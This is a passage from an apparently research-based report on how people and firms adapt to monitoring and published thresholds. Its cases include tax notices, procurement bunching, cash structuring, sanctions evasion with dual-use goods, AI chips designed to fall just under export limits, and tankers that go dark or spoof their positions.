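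The stamping machine still worked as an indicator, but health officials accepted so many excuses that its record lost much of its value. They faced complaints from the nurses and had little to gain from enforcing the rule. Allowing excuses was also less embarrassing than asking to abolish a scheme that required nurses to attend only half the time. The growth in exempt days would have been a good warning sign for their superiors, and Seva Mandir was sending graphs of it to the chief medical officer. Unlike the Chilean vendors, the nurses did not make up for monitored days on other days, and in the first months the monitored nurses were also present more often on days without monitoring.

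### Firms that learned what the tax office knew

Ecuador's tax authority can add up what a firm's customers say they paid it and compare the total with the revenue the firm declared. It first used this information on a large scale in 2011 and 2012, when it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared too little for 2008, 2009 or 2010, asking them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how the firms responded. The notices were not randomly assigned, but firms without one hardly ever amended old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the amendments. The years in question were already over, so firms could change only their paperwork.

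Only 11 to 19% of the notified firms filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived, and the tax authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it could not afford to do.

For 2009 and 2010, the notice stated the revenue that the tax office had calculated, and more than a third of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly that figure. Firms that corrected their revenue raised it by about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between what they had declared and the tax office's figure. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, often under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. If the tax office found $100,000 of missing revenue, a firm that adjusted its return would declare about $93,000 more revenue and $89,000 more costs, leaving less than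 $4,000 of extra profit to tax.

The notices for 2008 mentioned a discrepancy but not its size. Only 6% of amending firms matched the tax office's figure, and those that adjusted raised their reported revenue by 36 cents for each dollar of the gap. Telling firms the figure therefore produced more accurate revenue declarations, but it also showed them how little they had to admit. The calculated figure was a minimum, since it left out most cash sales to the public, and firms treated it as the amount to declare. The comparison between years isn't randomized, but the difference is large, and in both cases firms offset nearly all the extra revenue by reporting higher costs.

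Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes, in which a firm forgot both revenue and costs, explain much, because over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000 and 28% of the firms had originally declared no revenue.

### Another road, another day

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with the police in Rajasthan that tested whether drivers avoid checkpoints by taking a different road. The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011, in a state where checks on drunk drivers had been almost unknown. Each station chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then ran evening checkpoints only at the top-ranked place, others rotated among all three on random days, and others ran none. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints from one to three a week.

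Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and night-time deaths by 36% over the campaign and the three months after it. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues attribute reductions of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but in the main text those figures are for all checkpoints combined.

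The more often police checked at fixed checkpoints, the fewer drunk drivers they caught each night. The number caught did not fall in this way where the checkpoints rotated, and the accident figures suggest that drivers at the fixed sites had mostly learned to take another route. A police chief who saw only the numbers from the fixed checkpoints might well have mistaken the fall for a decline in drunk driving.

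One result does not fit that explanation. At the end of the campaign, police were supposed to run a single check at each station's second-best site, where fixed-checkpoint stations had never checked before, but 40% of stations did not run it. Fixed-checkpoint stations caught 32% fewer drivers in this check than stations with no campaign, though they should have caught more if drivers had moved to those sites. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road expected others nearby and avoided both roads. Drivers may therefore have moved to still other roads, or fewer may have moved than the accident figures imply.

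The researchers used the data to estimate what drivers believed and to simulate other campaigns. Since drivers had never seen such a crackdown and expected little checking on minor roads, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police might check any road. If drivers had known the true intensity and length of the police's plan from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the favourite road. This result supports telling drivers the plan, if they will believe it.

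People can also move the conduct to a day when no one is measuring it. Many American air-quality stations sample particle pollution only every sixth day, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared sampling days with other days using satellite readings, which are taken whether or not a station is sampling. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on sampling days. The difference was largest when a city was in danger of breaking the federal standard, and local authorities issued more air-quality warnings on sampling days. A six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so weekly changes in traffic or factory hours cannot explain the pattern. The effect is small given that the schedule has been public for years, perhaps because few sources of pollution can easily stop for one day in six.

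### From fish vendors to states and large firms

In these studies, people adapted fastest where avoiding compliance was easiest. Ecuadorian firms only had to type a second number, which they did on the same form where they corrected the first. Vendors in Chile needed a cooler and some experience, which took them a few weeks. The nurses needed superiors who would accept an excuse, and the scheme worked for about six months.

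Estimates like these depend on measuring conduct that the authority isn't watching. Shoppers asked for fish that was not on display, research staff visited nurses on unmonitored days, and satellites passed over on the days between samples. Without these second sources, each scheme would have looked better than it was. Officials who inspect exported AI servers usually have no comparable source.

Researchers also cannot run a trial like the Chilean one on governments or the largest companies, because there are too few of them. Even with 106 circuits, the ranges in the Chilean results were more than 25 points wide. A trial with a dozen exporters could detect only a very large effect, and the exporters would know one another.

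The Ecuadorian study offers a little evidence that higher stakes might not change the results. Firms offset the extra revenue they reported with extra costs at about the same rate whether the gap was small or ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even those larger sums are far below what a state would spend on a weapons programme, and the tax office could rarely punish the firms.

Large organisations probably learn faster than individual vendors, because they can pool what they learn. A Chilean vendor needed several visits to find the loopholes, though some information did spread between vendors. In uninspected markets within 10 km of an inspected one, 4% of vendors also hid or froze their hake. A company with twenty subsidiaries, or a government with a procurement agency, can learn from an inspection of any part of it. If an inspector's habits take six visits to learn, a company may learn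 them from one visit to each of six subsidiaries.

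## What happens around a published threshold?

A company needs several visits to learn an inspector's habits, but it can read a published threshold the day it appears. Anyone who would have ended up slightly above the threshold then has a reason to end up slightly below it. Economists call the resulting pile-up bunching. Researchers can measure it more easily than most forms of adaptation, because people who move below a limit leave a gap above it.

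Suppose a city must hold an open tender for any contract worth more than $100,000. An auditor sorts the city's contracts into price bands $5,000 wide and estimates from the other bands that each band near the limit should hold 100 contracts. But the band just below the limit holds 160 and the band just above it holds 40, so officials probably moved about 60 contracts from above the limit to below it.

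The figure of 100 is an estimate, since nobody can observe what officials would have done without the limit. Researchers usually leave out the bands near the limit, fit a smooth curve to the others and read the missing values off the curve. This method gives a wrong estimate if the limit is a figure people favour anyway. If officials had always favoured the round price of $100,000, so that the two bands held 130 and 70 contracts before the city introduced the limit, the limit moved only 30 contracts.

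Comparing the two sides also helps to show how officials got below the limit. An official can cut a $104,000 contract to $99,000 or divide it into two contracts of $52,000. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, call the first method shifting and the second splitting. Shifting moves a contract into the band just below the limit and leaves the total number unchanged. Splitting adds contracts much further down, where they look like ordinary small ones. If the city had 160 contracts just below the limit and 10 just above it, about 30 contracts would be missing from both bands, and officials might have split or cancelled them. The pile-up just below a limit therefore understates how much officials adapt wherever splitting is easy.

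### Czech building contracts

In July 2006 the Czech Republic relaxed its rules for public contracts below certain values. Until then, officials had to let any firm bid. Afterwards, if they expected a building contract to cost no more than 20 million Czech crowns (about $1 million), they could invite five or more firms of their choice. Officials estimated the value themselves, using unenforced cost standards that differed between agencies.

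Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, used this reform to measure bunching. An earlier version, a chapter in Palguta (2016), covers more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010. The smooth-curve method gave 581 more building contracts than expected in the 750,000 crowns below the limit. This excess is more than nine times the number expected in a single band of 250,000 crowns. With goods and services included, the excess was 1,364 contracts, or 11% of all the contracts officials awarded through the new procedure.

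Because Czech officials also favoured round numbers, the researchers preferred a second method, which compared each price band with the same band before the reform. By this method, the number of contracts in the last band below the limit more than doubled, rising by an estimated 156% for building work, 113% for goods and 182% for services. These estimates are smaller than those from the smooth curve.

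The pile-ups in goods and services appeared in the year of the reform. The pile-up in building contracts became clear in 2007, probably because building projects take longer to prepare, and then stayed at roughly the same size until 2010. Building costs rose during those years, so a type of project that cost 20 million crowns in 2007 would have cost more by 2010. But the pile-up stayed at 20 million, which suggests officials were aiming at the limit itself.

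The reform also affected who won the work. Czech companies could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, so nobody could trace the owners. Building contracts just below the limit became about three times as likely to go to companies with these shares, an increase of roughly three percentage points. Relative to officials' estimates, these companies' prices just below the limit were also 8.9 percentage points higher than those of firms with traceable owners. The anonymous companies may have done different work, and the data do not cover quality, so Palguta does not calculate an overall loss to the public.

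Officials elsewhere have adapted with less obvious harm. Colombian law requires an auction for every purchase, so an official who gets below a limit gains only a simpler type of auction. Ivars and Olave Cruz still found clear bunching below both of Colombia's main limits, mostly from shifting at the lower one and apparently from splitting at the higher one. They found almost no damage to results at the lower limit, and officials who cut a contract's value also paid less in the end. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found bunching in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. The bunching reduced the number of bidders but had mixed effects on the discounts they offered and positive effects on other outcomes.

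Bunching around a limit shows that people care about it, but an official who wants to favour a friend and one who wants to avoid paperwork produce the same bunching. To learn the reason, an authority needs other information, such as who won the contracts.

Moving a limit does not stop contracts from clustering just below it, but it can still help. The Czech government changed its procurement limits in 2012 and 2016, and Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, found building contracts concentrated just below the limits both before and after. Where the changes gave officials less freedom to choose bidders, final prices fell, except in contracts that went to politically connected firms.

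### Cash and the law against splitting

A Colombian official who cuts a contract's value spends less, but a bank customer who splits a cash deposit still deposits the same total and only prevents the report from being filed. In the 1980s, drug traffickers in Miami used groups of couriers known as "smurfs" to carry small deposits to different banks and branches, according to Lincoln Daily News, a local news site. Congress responded in October 1986 by making such splitting, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

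The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers transactions at "one or more" banks, so it applies to customers who split a sum among several banks, none of which sees the total. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

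Structuring is a crime only if its purpose is to evade the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because that is what was in the till does nothing wrong, but one who divides $12,000 into smaller deposits to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money is honestly earned and fully taxed. Before Congress outlawed structuring, a customer might have defended it as avoidance rather than evasion. But a bank clerk cannot see a customer's purpose, and the two shopkeepers may hand over identical deposits.

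The Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases between 2009 and 2014, or about 130 a year. With so few prosecutions, the law probably affects most customers through the banks' own checks for split deposits. Those checks also have drawbacks. GAO found that banks were sometimes unsure which transactions to combine into a daily total, and some police agencies told it that large combined reports about unrelated people were of no use to them.

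Cash reports cannot show how much structuring remains, because banks file them only for sums above the limit. Any cluster of transactions just below the limit would go unreported unless a customer looked suspicious. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, avoided this problem by using transaction records from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges. A new law required exchanges to check the identity of customers who converted cryptocurrency worth at least 1,000 dollars or euros into government-issued money, and the records covered transactions on both sides of that threshold. Nershi found patterns across the exchanges that were consistent with customers keeping their transactions below the threshold.

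US senators proposed in October 2025 to raise the cash reporting limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). That would spare many honest businesses a report, but the Czech experience suggests that structuring would move with the limit. Someone with $12,000 would no longer have a reason to split it, while someone with $35,000 would have as much reason as before.

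### Goods just below the nuclear limits

Governments also set limits for dual-use goods, ordinary industrial products that can help build weapons. A valve or a roll of carbon fibre needs an export licence if its size, strength or composition passes a published figure. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes from 2006, and in 2010 it set up a Panel of Experts to investigate violations. The panel's 2011 *Final Report* concluded that sanctions were slowing both programmes and had "clearly forced changes" in how Iran bought goods that fell below the limits.

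Three years later, the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) described 30 cases the Panel had investigated in the previous year. The goods were above the limits in three cases, one shipment of carbon fibre and two of aluminium alloy. They were below the limits in the other 27, and in most of these the Panel could not find any further connection to a banned programme or buyer. The Panel received no shipping documents in eight of the 30 cases.

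A shipment of several hundred inverters, which control the speed of electric motors, shows why these cases were difficult. An inverter has to run at about 1,000 hertz to drive the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Those in the shipment ran at up to 400 hertz, a range that is common in industry and that the rules did not control. Several experts told the Panel that upgrading some of them would not be technically difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. If the experts were right, a limit based on an inverter's frequency when it left the factory was a poor guide to what the inverter could do after modification.

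The limit for valves covered too little. The rules controlled only valves with a particular kind of seal, a minimum size and certain metals, and these make up a small share of the valves a large nuclear plant needs. The others resemble valves used in the petrochemical industry, for which Iran had an established and lawful demand. The Panel noted that Iran had used a petrochemical company as cover when buying valves for a reactor at Arak.

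Governments intercepted these 30 shipments, usually because of intelligence, and then chose to report them, so the cases do not show what share of Iran's purchases fell below the limits. Iran might have preferred goods below the limits because they were easier to buy, or might have needed mostly such goods anyway. In 2015 the Panel reported no newly confirmed cases from the previous year. It suggested that either Iran was buying less or some governments were withholding reports to protect the nuclear negotiations, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement*. The same summary lists seeking goods just below the limits among Iran's well-known methods.

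The limits still mattered, because some goods below them did not perform well enough. Iran sought high-grade carbon fibre for centrifuge rotors even though it was controlled. *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* (Lincy and Mostatabi, 2018) describes four shipments to Iran that the United Arab Emirates seized in 2016 and 2017. They included tungsten, capacitors and other goods that met the criteria for control.

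### Catch-all controls and their price

The 27 shipments below the limits were stopped because many governments also have catch-all controls. These require a licence for any product, listed or not, if the seller knows or should know that it is meant for a forbidden use or buyer. A buyer cannot avoid them by choosing a slightly weaker valve, because they depend on the valve's intended use.

The seller then has to judge the buyer, which can be hard. In one of the Panel's later cases, a Finnish manufacturer agreed in 2011 to sell a frequency converter (another name for an inverter) to an engineering company in Pakistan. The freight forwarder then asked, without telling the manufacturer, to have the recipient on the air waybill changed to a company in Tehran. Customs officers in Dubai held the goods because the documents did not match. A catch-all rule could hardly have made the Finnish company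 refuse the sale, since the paperwork it had seen named a buyer in Pakistan.

Other clues are easier to notice. Some of the weaker carbon fibre that Iran wanted was supposedly for reinforcing concrete, but the Panel pointed out that builders more commonly use glass fibre, which is cheaper. An engineer at the supplier might spot that, but a clerk who processes hundreds of orders probably would not. A court might later have to decide whether the company should have known.

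This uncertainty is a drawback of catch-all controls. An exporter can measure a valve to find out whether a published limit applies, but under a catch-all rule it might refuse honest customers to be safe. Suppose a valve order would bring a profit of $5,000, and selling to a forbidden user would bring a penalty of $1 million. If the exporter thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will later find that it should have known, the expected penalty is $10,000, so it does better to refuse, even if it is 99% certain that the customer is honest. A less careful competitor might accept the same order, so the rule can also move trade from cautious firms to careless ones.

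Authorities can reduce the uncertainty by telling exporters more about what forbidden buyers want. In 2011 the Panel recommended publishing national lists of critical items. Lincy and Mostatabi later proposed a list of goods that Iran had sought illegally, including some just below the limits, though forbidden buyers could read such a list too.

### Chips made to fit the limits

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data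 with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results, so slow links leave some of the chips' computing power unused.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both numbers, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by reducing either. About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it also cut the link speed of the H100 and sold the result as the H800. Both chips kept the full processing performance of the originals.

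BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. Any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. BIS also added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each below the limit, to do the work of one large one. Exporters of lower-scoring data-centre chips had to at least notify BIS before export if the chips had a processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

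Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, about 1% below the first of these limits, and a density of 2.9, about 9% below the second.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
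| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Designing and selling these chips was lawful. Nvidia made products that did not need a licence under the limits, unlike the smugglers who sent chips above the limits to China without one. In tax terms, Nvidia's approach was avoidance, though a government that publishes a technical limit normally expects manufacturers to build to it. American officials still objected. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that let China do advanced AI work, she would control the new chip the next day.

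The government took 16 months to control the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the chip to China would need a licence, even though the H20 was below the published limits. It said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, reasoning like that of a catch-all control, which depends on how an item is used. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which the 2023 limits did not measure. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use as planned. A company that had followed the published numbers thus faced the same uncertainty as a valve exporter. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20.

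### Did the chip limits fail?

The success of a limit that leads to weaker chips depends on how much weaker they are at the work that worries the government. The first limits did poorly by this measure. The H800 could do as many calculations as the H100, and good engineers could work around its slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 came close to the leading American models when it was released in December 2024.

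The second limits had more effect. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a developer who wants the power of 1,000 H100s needs about 6,700 H20s. Those would use nearly four times as much electricity, and the developer would also need more links, buildings and staff. Buying many weaker chips is a form of splitting, but it costs the buyer extra money, unlike dividing a cash deposit. Without the limits, Chinese customers could have bought the H100, so for training large models the limits did some of what the government wanted.

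The same limits did much less to restrict the use of models that developers had already trained. A model writing a long answer must read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. BIS had limited calculation but did not measure memory speed, which Nvidia made about a fifth faster in the H20 than in the H100. The 2025 licence requirement addressed this, but only after Nvidia had been selling the H20 for more than a year.

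In the Czech case, the limit failed to keep some contracts open to all bidders because an official could get below it by cutting the estimated value by a few per cent, which left the project almost unchanged. A chip limit is harder to set, because a chip has several important features and the one that matters most depends on the task. A government can include more features in the test, as BIS did with density, but each addition makes it harder for a manufacturer to predict which chips it will be allowed to sell.

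In January 2026 BIS moved away from relying on technical limits alone. Its new rule replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The rule applies to chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second, which includes Nvidia's H200, a faster-memory version of the H100. Exporters must meet conditions that include customer screening, independent testing of the chips in the United States and limits on who may use them remotely. A separate 25% tariff applies when chips bound for export enter the United States.

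Manufacturers can still design chips to fit the numerical limits in the new rule, and the permitted chips are far more powerful than the H20. But a chip below the limits does not qualify automatically, because the exporter must also satisfy BIS about the buyer and the use. This gives BIS a second chance to stop a sale, provided that someone can check whether the exporter's statements are true once the chips are in China. Morrison Foerster expects these checks to require more staff and money as licensed trade grows.

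## How did sanctioned shippers and traders react to known warning signs?

Tankers report on themselves, much as exporters of AI chips tell BIS who will use the chips. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and heading by radio so that other vessels can avoid them. An international safety convention requires most large ships on international voyages to keep AIS on. Satellites now pick up the signals, so an insurer in London can follow a tanker across the Indian Ocean, and governments use the tracks to look for sanctions violations.

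The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Sanctions*, a circular from the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's tankers, explains why AIS, the ship-tracking system, is poorly suited to detecting sanctions evasion. A captain may lawfully switch it off for the ship's safety, receivers sometimes miss a signal, and the equipment does not reliably stop a crew from entering false details.

### How silence became a warning sign

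To load Iranian oil unobserved, a tanker's crew can stop transmitting the ship's position before reaching the port. This leaves a gap in the ship's track, and US officials began asking insurers to look for these gaps. An early request concerned tankers in the East China Sea that might be supplying North Korea. In Lloyd's List's *US urges marine insurers to adopt North Korea AIS switch-off clauses*, the lawyer Leigh Hansson predicted that officials would ask an insurer whether the published red flags were present and what it had done about them. Penalties could reach twice the value of the transaction.

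The broadest request came in May 2020, when the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, issued *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices* (2020) with the State Department and the Coast Guard. The advisory listed disabling or manipulating AIS first among seven deceptive practices. It suggested that insurers check a ship's AIS history before covering it and warn clients that they could lose their insurance over unexplained gaps in transmission. Ports could turn away ships with a history of disabling or manipulating AIS, and oil traders could review two years of signals and write an "AIS switch-off" clause into their contracts. Banks could add checks for clients who own or operate ships. The advisory created no legal duties, but a firm that ignored it would have found it harder to plead ignorance later.

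The same advisory described ships that broadcast a false name or identification number. Officials therefore knew about falsification before they told the whole industry to watch for ships that stopped broadcasting, so the advisory cannot be the only reason that falsification spread.

### Sorting tankers into dark and ordinary

Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Uncharted*, estimated how much oil moves on "dark ships", tankers that hide their movements. They used about 330 million AIS records from 2017 to 2023, covering some 2,160 crude oil tankers a year. Nobody has a reliable list of past evaders to train a program on, so the researchers scored every voyage for suspicious signs and had a program sort the ships into two groups by similar features.

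A voyage scores 1 if it openly starts or ends at a port in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Venezuela or Russia after sanctions on that country began. For other voyages, the researchers look for a long signal gap during which the ship could have visited such a port or met another silent tanker to transfer oil, and for odd movement, such as unusually slow or uneven speed or a long detour. A voyage with both signs scores 1, and one with a single sign scores 0.5. A tanker that makes two open calls at Iranian ports, three voyages with a suspicious gap but normal movement, and five ordinary voyages would average 0.35. The program combines this average with the ship's age, the size of its operator, the safety record of its flag state and how often it sits almost still for two weeks.

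On average, the program classed 555 tankers a year as dark, about a quarter of the fleet. Assuming that each sailed fully loaded, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimated that dark ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, up from 7.8 million in a version of the paper about four months earlier. The earlier version had almost the same average number of dark tankers (558), so the increase probably came from how the researchers counted voyages and cargoes rather than from finding more ships.

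On the paper's figures, dark ships carried at most about 9% of seaborne crude. The paper equates the 9.3 million tonnes they carried with 7% of all recorded crude exports and notes that ships carry more than three-quarters of the crude trade. It also describes the 9.3 million tonnes as nearly half of the seaborne crude exports recorded in UN trade statistics, but those records must leave out most seaborne oil.

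The method also divides the fleet into two groups every year, so it would find a "dark" group even if nobody was evading sanctions. In slides for a talk, Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Financial Innovation*, reports that the method had classed as dark 12 of the 14 tankers that the United States sanctioned on 30 July 2025. This outside check is encouraging about how many violators the method finds, but it doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which matters because an honest owner can also run an old ship under a cheap flag.

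Signal gaps were a poor indicator on their own. In some years, dark and ordinary tankers had long gaps on similar shares of their voyages. This is partly because a gap counted as long only if it exceeded 99% of the intervals between that ship's own signals, so a ship that was often silent had a higher threshold. Gaps were of little use until the researchers also considered where they occurred.

If a ship falsifies its position without going silent, the method finds no gap, and the false track may show no visit to a forbidden port. The other inputs can still catch it. In February 2023 the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* broadcast a position west of Japan while it was loading oil 250 miles away at the Russian port of Kozmino, and the program classed it as dark. Evaders with newer ships and more believable tracks would be harder to find. The estimate also leaves out about 700 crude tankers a year that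 broadcast no AIS signal at all, some because they are out of service and some to hide. Wider definitions give much higher counts. In June 2026 the American Action Forum put the "shadow fleet", which also includes ships carrying refined products outside Western insurance and oversight, at 2,500 to 3,000 vessels.

### Did silence stop working after 2020?

Ships still went missing from AIS records after OFAC told the industry what to look for in its advisory. A satellite photographed the tanker *Roma* loading at Iran's Kharg Island in August 2022 with its transmitter off, and the ship was missing from the AIS record for more than 40% of 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that suspicious gaps increased near Russia's Black Sea and Baltic ports after Western governments restricted Russian oil in late 2022, more than two years after the advisory. Some of the Black Sea increase may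 have come from wartime jamming, which also interrupts ships' position reports.

Iran's trade did not shrink either. The International Group cites estimates that Iranian oil exports rose from 340,000 barrels a day after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 to 1.3 million in March 2021. OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders on Detecting and Mitigating Iranian Oil* (2025) put crude exports alone at about 1.6 million. These figures show that a shipper could keep working while displaying a red flag that every insurer knew about. They don't measure the effect of the advisory, because demand recovered from the pandemic during this period and US enforcement varied in strictness.

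A warning sign only hurts a ship that has to deal with someone who checks for it. Fernández-Villaverde argues that evaders tend to leave the transparent system rather than lie inside it. A tanker can sail under a registry that asks few questions and buy cover from an insurer that overlooks the warning signs. In July 2024 OFAC sanctioned one such insurer, a Seychelles-registered company, for covering ships in a smuggling network linked to the Houthis in Yemen.

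### Ships that keep transmitting

Other sanctioned ships still need ordinary ports and insurers, so switching off their transponders causes them problems. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, give this as the reason some send false positions instead. A false track fills the gap that a compliance officer would look for. It can fool an analyst who follows the ship from another continent, though not a harbour pilot who can see it.

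The researchers mainly studied outside interference, in which a transmitter on land or in the air misleads the receivers of many ships at once. They examined the tracks of about 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and looked for movements no ship could make. When many ships in an area jumped in the same way, they attributed the jumps to outside interference. When only one did, the cause could be a faulty transmitter, two ships using the same identification number, or a crew falsifying its own position. To find likely cases of crews falsifying positions, they checked the ships against US, EU and UK sanctions lists.

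Several governments sanctioned the tanker *Hyperion* in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. While it was travelling between Russia's Pacific coast and China, its position signal showed it circling at points on land near Vladivostok. Signals from other ships on the same route showed nothing similar.

Raymaker and colleagues count between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably falsified their positions, depending on which of two rules they apply. The strict rule requires at least 70% of a ship's reports in a half-hour period to be impossible. The loose rule counts a ship after a single report that places it on land, implies a speed above 60 knots or lies more than 5 km from where its previous motion would put it. Before the researchers cleaned the data, 36% of all vessels had at least one report that failed the 5-km test, so the loose rule would count many honest ships.

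The same two rules, applied to outside interference, show how much the answer can depend on the choice.

| Where | Ships under the strict rule | Ships under the loose rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 | 2.5 |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 | 17 |
| Canary Islands, peak month | 7 | 403 | 58 |
| Sanctioned ships, own falsification | 16 | 215 | 13 |

In the Black Sea, where interference is heavy and often lasts for days, the loose and strict rules roughly agree. Around the Canary Islands, most ships that fail the loose rule had only scattered bad reports. The sanctioned ships fall between these two patterns, so many of the 215 cases may be glitches. Some sanctioned ships' identification numbers also appeared on other vessels, and it is often impossible to tell from the data whether the sanctioned ship was hiding or another ship was impersonating it.

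The true number could be above the upper figure of 215, because both rules look for impossible motion and a crew that broadcasts a believable track can pass them. The International Group warns that the most sophisticated false tracks are very realistic. The study covers about ten weeks, too short to show whether falsification is increasing. The International Group was concerned that it was, and noted that simply not broadcasting remained common among less sophisticated evaders. *Maritime State of Play Report* (Domballe, 2023), an S&P Global analysis, likewise found that tactics regulators had described were changing or becoming more extreme. These observations come from people who follow the industry closely, but nobody has compared ships that faced the checks with similar ships that did not.

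False positions are also a poor warning sign in the waters that matter for Russian oil. The passenger ship *Astoria Grande* sailed lawfully between Sochi, Istanbul and Trabzon, but interference made parts of its recorded track appear as circles. A bank that refused every ship with an impossible track in the Black Sea would refuse hundreds of innocent ones.

### Checking the signal against something else

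Exposing a realistic false track requires information that the ship's crew did not supply. A satellite photograph may show empty sea at the ship's reported position, or the ship at a loading terminal. Satellite radar can detect a ship at night or through cloud, and some satellites can pick up signals from a ship's navigation radar. OFAC also recommends a second reporting system, Long-Range Identification and Tracking, which sends a ship's position to its flag state. That helps only if the flag state checks the data, and OFAC notes that tankers carrying Iranian oil tend to use registries with low standards.

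Cost keeps these checks rare. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used images to confirm selected cases, including *Roma* and a transfer between two tankers in the Persian Gulf, and wrote that only the price of the images limited how many they could check. AIS records for the whole crude tanker fleet cost them far less per ship. An agency with the same constraint would have to use cheaper indicators to choose which ships to photograph. A false track that raised no suspicion would therefore also help a ship avoid being photographed and exposed.

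Some evaders have also adapted to satellite images. The International Group's insurers have seen cases in which evaders appeared to know when a satellite would take pictures and timed their cargo transfers accordingly, much as American polluters appear to take account of the days when air monitors take samples. Others repainted decks or covered parts of the ship to confuse automated recognition.

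The cargo itself is harder to disguise. According to OFAC's 2025 guidance, laboratory tests can reveal chemical signatures unique to Iranian oil fields, so a refinery that doubts a certificate of origin can test a sample. But evaders can make the origin harder to identify by blending crude from several sources, and a buyer who wants discounted Iranian oil has no reason to order the test.

### Goods that left Europe and did not arrive

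After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned many exports to Russia. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found that direct EU exports to Russia fell sharply while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. Economists at Brookings judged the export boom to the region too large for local demand to explain, though they called the evidence circumstantial. The indicator had been the destination written on the export form, and trade shifted from one destination to another.

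Comparing European and Kyrgyz customs records can show whether exports reached their declared destination. Suppose European customs officers recorded €20 million of machinery exports a year to Kyrgyzstan before the war and €100 million afterwards, and Kyrgyz officers now record €60 million of machinery arriving from Europe. Of the €80 million increase, €40 million reached Kyrgyzstan, where traders may have sold some of it on to Russia. The other €40 million never arrived. Goods travelling overland to Central Asia often cross Russia, so the missing machinery most likely stayed there.

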